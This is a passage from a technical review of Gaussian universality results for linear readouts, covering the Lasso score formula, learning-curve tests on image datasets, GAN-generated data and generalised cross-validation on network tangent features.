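where ρ is the original penalty. The numbers ν and β and the vector a come from equations that use the actual joint distribution of inputs and labels. When Σ = I and ρ is the Lasso penalty λ Σⱼ|θⱼ|, each weight has an explicit formula. It is zero if |aⱼ − βGⱼ| ≤ λ, and otherwise it is aⱼ − βGⱼ, shrunk towards zero by λ and divided by ν.

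To connect the surrogate to the training problem, Zhang and colleagues keep each training example with probability t and multiply the surrogate's coefficients ν, β²/2 and a by 1 − t. This gives the surrogate at t = 0 and the original problem at t = 1. The average minimum nearly satisfies a differential equation of Hamilton–Jacobi type, which implies that the mean readout and the variance of the score stay almost constant as t goes from 0 to 1. The argument never differentiates the penalty, so it also applies to the Lasso, whose penalty has kinks.

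For a fixed test input x, the score is then nearly Gaussian over training sets, with mean m·x and variance v², once the approximation error is averaged over x. In binary classification the error approaches

E[Φ(−y m·x/v)],

where Φ is the standard Gaussian distribution function and the average runs over the real distribution of x and y. The distribution of m·x can have any shape that the Poincaré inequality allows.

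The Lasso also shows that the score formula doesn't need an assumption as strong as minimiser universality. The Lasso can set a weight to exactly zero for many training sets, and such a weight is not Gaussian even when the inputs are. The score formula still holds because the score averages over many weights. Cosme Louart has proved that fixed projections of the readout are Gaussian when the penalty is quadratic and the loss is smooth.

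| | Yaakoubi and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Equations for m and v | conditional on a conjecture | proved |
| Gaussian noise in the score | assumed | proved |
| Penalty | smooth and strongly convex | strongly convex, or pure Lasso |
| Squared loss | covered | not covered |

The proof excludes the squared loss because the slope of that loss is unbounded, and Zhang and colleagues say that covering it would need extra estimates. For the Lasso, the proof also requires that no projection of the inputs concentrate near zero, which rules out features that are exactly zero for a fixed share of the inputs. The final result gives no rate of convergence.

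In simulations with 200 examples and 400 features, the scores of a fixed test input across many training sets were close to Gaussian when the inputs satisfied the inequality, and visibly non-Gaussian when the inputs were heavy-tailed. Individual Lasso weights were non-Gaussian.

A second experiment, based on a data set of diamonds, used Lasso logistic regression with 512 examples and 256 features to predict whether a diamond costs more than $3,000. The new formula closely matched the measured classification errors across a range of penalties. Zhang and colleagues also tried the equations of Yaakoubi and colleagues with a smoothed Lasso penalty, although this falls outside that theory's assumptions. The resulting curves did not match the measured errors. The equations reproduced the overall distribution of the scores but underestimated the variance v². This underestimate is easy to overlook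 because m·x contributes most of the spread.

Gaussian mixtures also failed to predict the error on the original data. With one Gaussian per class, the mixture formulas matched simulations on data drawn from the fitted mixture, so the mixture must have described the original data poorly. With ten Gaussians per class, a visible gap remained. The original data were partly synthetic, since Zhang and colleagues had smoothed the features with Gaussian noise and added independent noise coordinates. This smoothing makes discrete attributes continuous, as the Poincaré inequality requires.

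## How well does it describe real data?

Photographs and handwritten digits do not meet the theorems' conditions. The images fall into classes, their pixel values are not Gaussian, and nobody knows the rule that produces their labels. But the equivalent Gaussian model depends only on means and covariances, which can be estimated from a large data set.

### How to run the test

Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, set out the standard procedure. Take a data set of N images with labels +1 and −1, and a feature map that turns each image into p features with mean zero. Three measurements on the whole data set are enough:

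- the p × p covariance matrix of the features
- the covariance of each feature with the label
- the mean square of the labels, which is 1 here.

These numbers go into the equations for the overlaps, which give Q, M and V for any sample size n and penalty λ. For ridge regression, the predicted squared test error is 1 + Q − 2M, and the predicted training error is this divided by (1 + V)². The experimenter then draws n images at random, fits the readout and measures its error, repeating this for a range of n.

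The theory also assumes a teacher, but applying it to ridge regression doesn't require identifying one. Any linear teacher that reproduces every label enters the equations only through the second and third measurements, so all such teachers give the same prediction.

The procedure tests the general equivalent Gaussian model, not the noisy linear one. With p = 1,953, the covariance matrix has about 1.9 million distinct entries, all taken from the data, whereas the noisy linear model describes the activation with only three numbers. A match here is therefore weak evidence that the features act like a linear map plus noise.

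### Where the predictions hold and where they fail

Loureiro and colleagues ran the comparison on several image tasks, averaging each over 10 random draws of the training set.

| Images and task | Features | Fit | Error measured | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, odd or even | raw pixels; 1,953 random erf features; 1,953 scattering features; a kernel | ridge | squared | matches |
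| Fashion-MNIST, worn above or below the waist | 2,352 features from a trained network | ridge | squared | matches |
| MNIST digits, odd or even | fixed feature map | ridge | wrong signs | fails |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, animal or not | 1,024 grey pixels | logistic | wrong signs | fails |
| MNIST digits, 8 or 9 | kernel from a neural network | ridge | squared | fails when n is close to N = 7,000 |

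The scattering transform is a fixed cascade of wavelet filters. The predictions for MNIST included the double descent peak, in the right place for each feature map.

The Fashion-MNIST features came from a three-layer ReLU network trained on the whole data set. Loureiro and colleagues froze the network after 0, 5, 50 and 200 passes through the data and used its last hidden layer as the feature map. The predicted curve was accurate at each stage, even though training reduced the covariance matrix from full rank to rank 380. The training data included the test images and their labels, so these curves do not show how well the network would classify new images. They are still a fair test of the theory, because the prediction and the measurement use the same features.

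The failure near n = N comes from treating a finite data set as the whole population. The assumed teacher reproduces all 7,000 labels exactly, so the theory predicts that the error vanishes as n approaches 7,000, but the measured error levels off. The procedure therefore needs a pool of images much larger than the training set.

### Why the squared error is the easy case

The ridge readout has an explicit formula, and its squared error depends on the data only through the sample and population covariances. Random matrix theory shows that the relevant combinations of these covariances converge to the same values for many other distributions as for the Gaussian. There are exceptions, such as the mixture of short and long inputs in the previous section, but the image features in these experiments apparently weren't one.

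The MNIST results show that an error curve can match the Gaussian prediction even when the data are not Gaussian. The two ridge tests use the same readout and differ only in how they measure its error. The prediction is right for the squared error but wrong for the fraction of wrong signs, which depends on the whole distribution of the readout's score.

This effect can be large. Suppose the score has correlation 0.8 with the label and is scaled to minimise the squared error, which is then 0.36. The Gaussian model replaces the label with a Gaussian number and compares its sign with the score's, which gives an error rate of arccos(0.8)/π, or 20.5%. A real label takes only two values. If the scores within each class are Gaussian with equal spread, each class mean lies 4/3 standard deviations from the boundary, and the error rate is 9.1% for the same squared error.

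Logistic regression adds a second difficulty because its readout depends on more than covariances. On CIFAR-10, with n = 2,048, the histogram of scores departed from the predicted Gaussian, most clearly in the tails. Many different teachers also give the right sign on every image but lead to different predictions. Loureiro and colleagues leave open whether some other teacher would reproduce the measured curve.

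### Labels that are coin flips

Random labels are the other favourable case. Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues (2022), in *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels*, gave every image a label by tossing a coin and asked how well a linear classifier could fit the result. The test error is 50% whatever the inputs are, so they compared only training losses. Their data were

- MNIST with random erf features
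- Fashion-MNIST with scattering features
- grey CIFAR-10 with random ReLU features
- a set of 100,000 small ImageNet photographs with random tanh features.

The measured losses lay on the curve for a single Gaussian with the same covariance for the squared and hinge losses, and for the logistic loss on the ImageNet photographs.

The reason is a symmetry. Flipping every label flips the sign of the fitted readout, and the flipped labels are just as likely as the original ones, so the average readout m is zero. Yaakoubi and colleagues write a fresh score as m·x plus Gaussian noise. The shape of the data affects the score only through the first term, which vanishes when the labels are random. Gerace and colleagues prove a version of this for Gaussian clusters that share one covariance matrix. If the loss treats the two classes alike, the cluster centres have no effect on the limiting training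 loss. If there is also no penalty and the minimiser is unique, the covariance has no effect either.

The squared-loss result is weaker evidence than it looks. With a vanishing penalty, the training losses for all the data sets fell on the curve ½(1 − p/n) for n > p, which gives 0.25 at n = 2p. But coin-flip labels are pure noise, and least squares on pure noise has the same average training loss for any full-rank inputs, as with the mixture of short and long inputs in the previous section. The hinge and logistic curves are better evidence, because no such identity guarantees that they agree across data sets.

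On raw pixels, Gerace and colleagues found very small deviations from the single-Gaussian prediction, which they attribute to differences between the covariances of the classes. In grey CIFAR-10, pictures of airplanes have a visibly different correlation matrix from those of automobiles and trucks, and both random features and scattering make the three matrices more alike. They also built a mixture of two clusters in 900 dimensions, with very different covariances, for which the single Gaussian gives the wrong loss. The gap was small even though they had tuned the example to make it visible.

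### Images from generative networks

A generative network turns a vector of independent Gaussian numbers into an image. The experimenter can generate unlimited realistic inputs this way, and so estimate the covariances as accurately as needed.

Goldt and colleagues generated inputs with generative adversarial networks (GANs, which learn by trying to fool a second network) and normalising flows (invertible networks), pre-trained on CIFAR images. A two-layer teacher network computed the labels from the hidden Gaussian vector, not the pixels. They tested a narrow two-layer network that saw each example once and a readout fitted to fixed features, and the predicted test errors matched the simulations for both. Their theorem covers only single-layer generators, so for these deep generators the agreement is evidence for a conjecture.

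Loureiro and colleagues tested a harder case, logistic regression on learned features. Their GAN turned 100 Gaussian numbers into colour images of 3,072 values, and a network trained on real CIFAR-10 photographs supplied the labels. A separate network, trained on 30,000 generated images, supplied the features. They estimated the covariances from a million generated images, to a precision of about 10⁻⁵. The predicted classification errors and training losses closely matched the measured ones. The theory also reproduced the odd result that untrained features did better than features from early in training.

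The theory succeeds in this experiment but fails for logistic regression on real CIFAR-10 photographs. The two experiments differ in their labels as well as their images. The generated images were labelled by a network whose last layer is linear, which suits the theory, while the photographs were labelled by people. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the images from the effect of the labels.

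Seddik, Louart and colleagues (2020), in *Random Matrix Theory Proves that Deep Learning Representations of GAN-data …*, explain why generated images suit this kind of theory. A GAN makes an image by passing a Gaussian vector through a network, and each layer of a typical network is Lipschitz, so it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. A Lipschitz function of a Gaussian vector is concentrated, meaning that any smooth measurement of it stays close to its average. Seddik and colleagues prove that, for classes of concentrated vectors, the matrix of inner products between examples behaves to leading order as if each class were replaced by a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance.

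The theorem's prediction was checked on 1,500 images of mushrooms, pizzas and hamburgers from the BigGAN generator, which were passed through three standard image networks (ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-201). The eigenvalues and two leading eigenvectors of the matrix of inner products between the networks' outputs matched those for a Gaussian mixture. They also matched for real ImageNet photographs of the same three classes, although the theorem does not cover real photographs.

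Seddik and colleagues did not measure test errors. Their result carries over to methods such as least squares, whose fit depends on the data through the inner-product matrix. It does not always carry over to logistic regression, because concentrated features can still have two-peaked distributions, and a readout that relies on a few such features gives a non-Gaussian score.

### Predicting the error from the training set alone

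The procedure of Loureiro and colleagues needs a pool of labelled data much larger than the training set, which a practitioner would rather use for training. In *More Than a Toy*, Wei, Hu and Steinhardt (2022) avoided this problem with generalised cross-validation, which estimates the generalisation error by dividing the training error by the square of a factor computed from the training set. For ridge regression, this factor is close to 1/(1 + V), because fitting makes the residuals of training examples about 1 + V times smaller than those of fresh examples. If the training error is 0.05 and the factor is 0.4, the predicted generalisation error is 0.05/0.4², or about 0.31.

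Wei and colleagues used the tangent features of residual networks, a common type of image classifier. Each feature is the derivative of the network's output with respect to one of its weights, so there are millions of them. Ridge regression on these features works well. On CIFAR-100, it misclassified 19.0% of test images, compared with 15.9% for retraining the whole network and 33.9% for a linear fit to its last layer.

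In tests that varied the sample size and the penalty on each of five data sets, over 90% of the predictions had an error of at most 0.09, in both absolute and relative terms. The table gives the correlation between predicted and measured test error for this method and two older approaches.

| Data and network | Cross-validation formula | Eigenvalues only | Norm of the readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, untrained ResNet-18 | 0.996 | 0.080 | −0.584 |
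| CIFAR-10, pretrained ResNet-18 | 0.999 | 0.977 | −0.641 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained ResNet-34 | 0.996 | 0.846 | −0.507 |
| Flowers-102, pretrained ResNet-50 | 0.999 | 0.665 | −0.786 |
| Food-101, pretrained ResNet-101 | 0.979 | 0.718 | −0.483 |

The norm of the readout, which many classical error bounds use, trends the wrong way throughout, growing with more data while the error falls. The eigenvalue formula did worse than cross-validation even though Wei and colleagues had fitted its two free parameters to the measured errors.

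The predictions were least accurate for small penalties, where the theoretical guarantee is also weakest. Wei and colleagues prove that the estimate works if the sample covariance obeys a local form of the Marchenko–Pastur law, and their bound on its error is roughly 1/(λ√n). This bound is useless when λ is of order 1/n, which is a natural choice. The law holds for Gaussian features but also for any linear function of independent variables, and they expect it to hold more widely. The experiments therefore support the random matrix law rather than the assumption that the features are Gaussian.

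The same theory explains why pretraining helps. On CIFAR-100, the error of the best-tuned fit fell like n^(−0.124) with pretrained features and n^(−0.014) with untrained ones, so doubling the data cut the error by about 8% and 1% respectively. If the i-th eigenvalue of the feature covariance shrinks like i^(−1−γ) and the squared coefficient of the target along that direction shrinks like i^(−δ), the theory predicts that the error falls like n^(−(γ+δ)).

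| ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 | γ | δ | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.482 | −0.466 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Pretrained | 0.257 | −0.128 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

Pretraining makes the eigenvalues fall more slowly, which on its own would make learning harder. Pretraining still helps because the target then lies more along the directions with large eigenvalues. A theory based only on the inputs would not account for this.

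### Keeping the real distribution in the formula

These five studies all used images, and none of them tested features from transformers. The favourable results with real labels on real images are for the squared error. For other losses, the 2026 score formula of Zhang and colleagues uses the actual joint distribution of features and labels instead of a Gaussian approximation. They note that a Gaussian mixture could imitate the resulting distribution of scores but might need many components. Because the formula needs the real distribution as an input, applying it to a new data set again takes a large sample.
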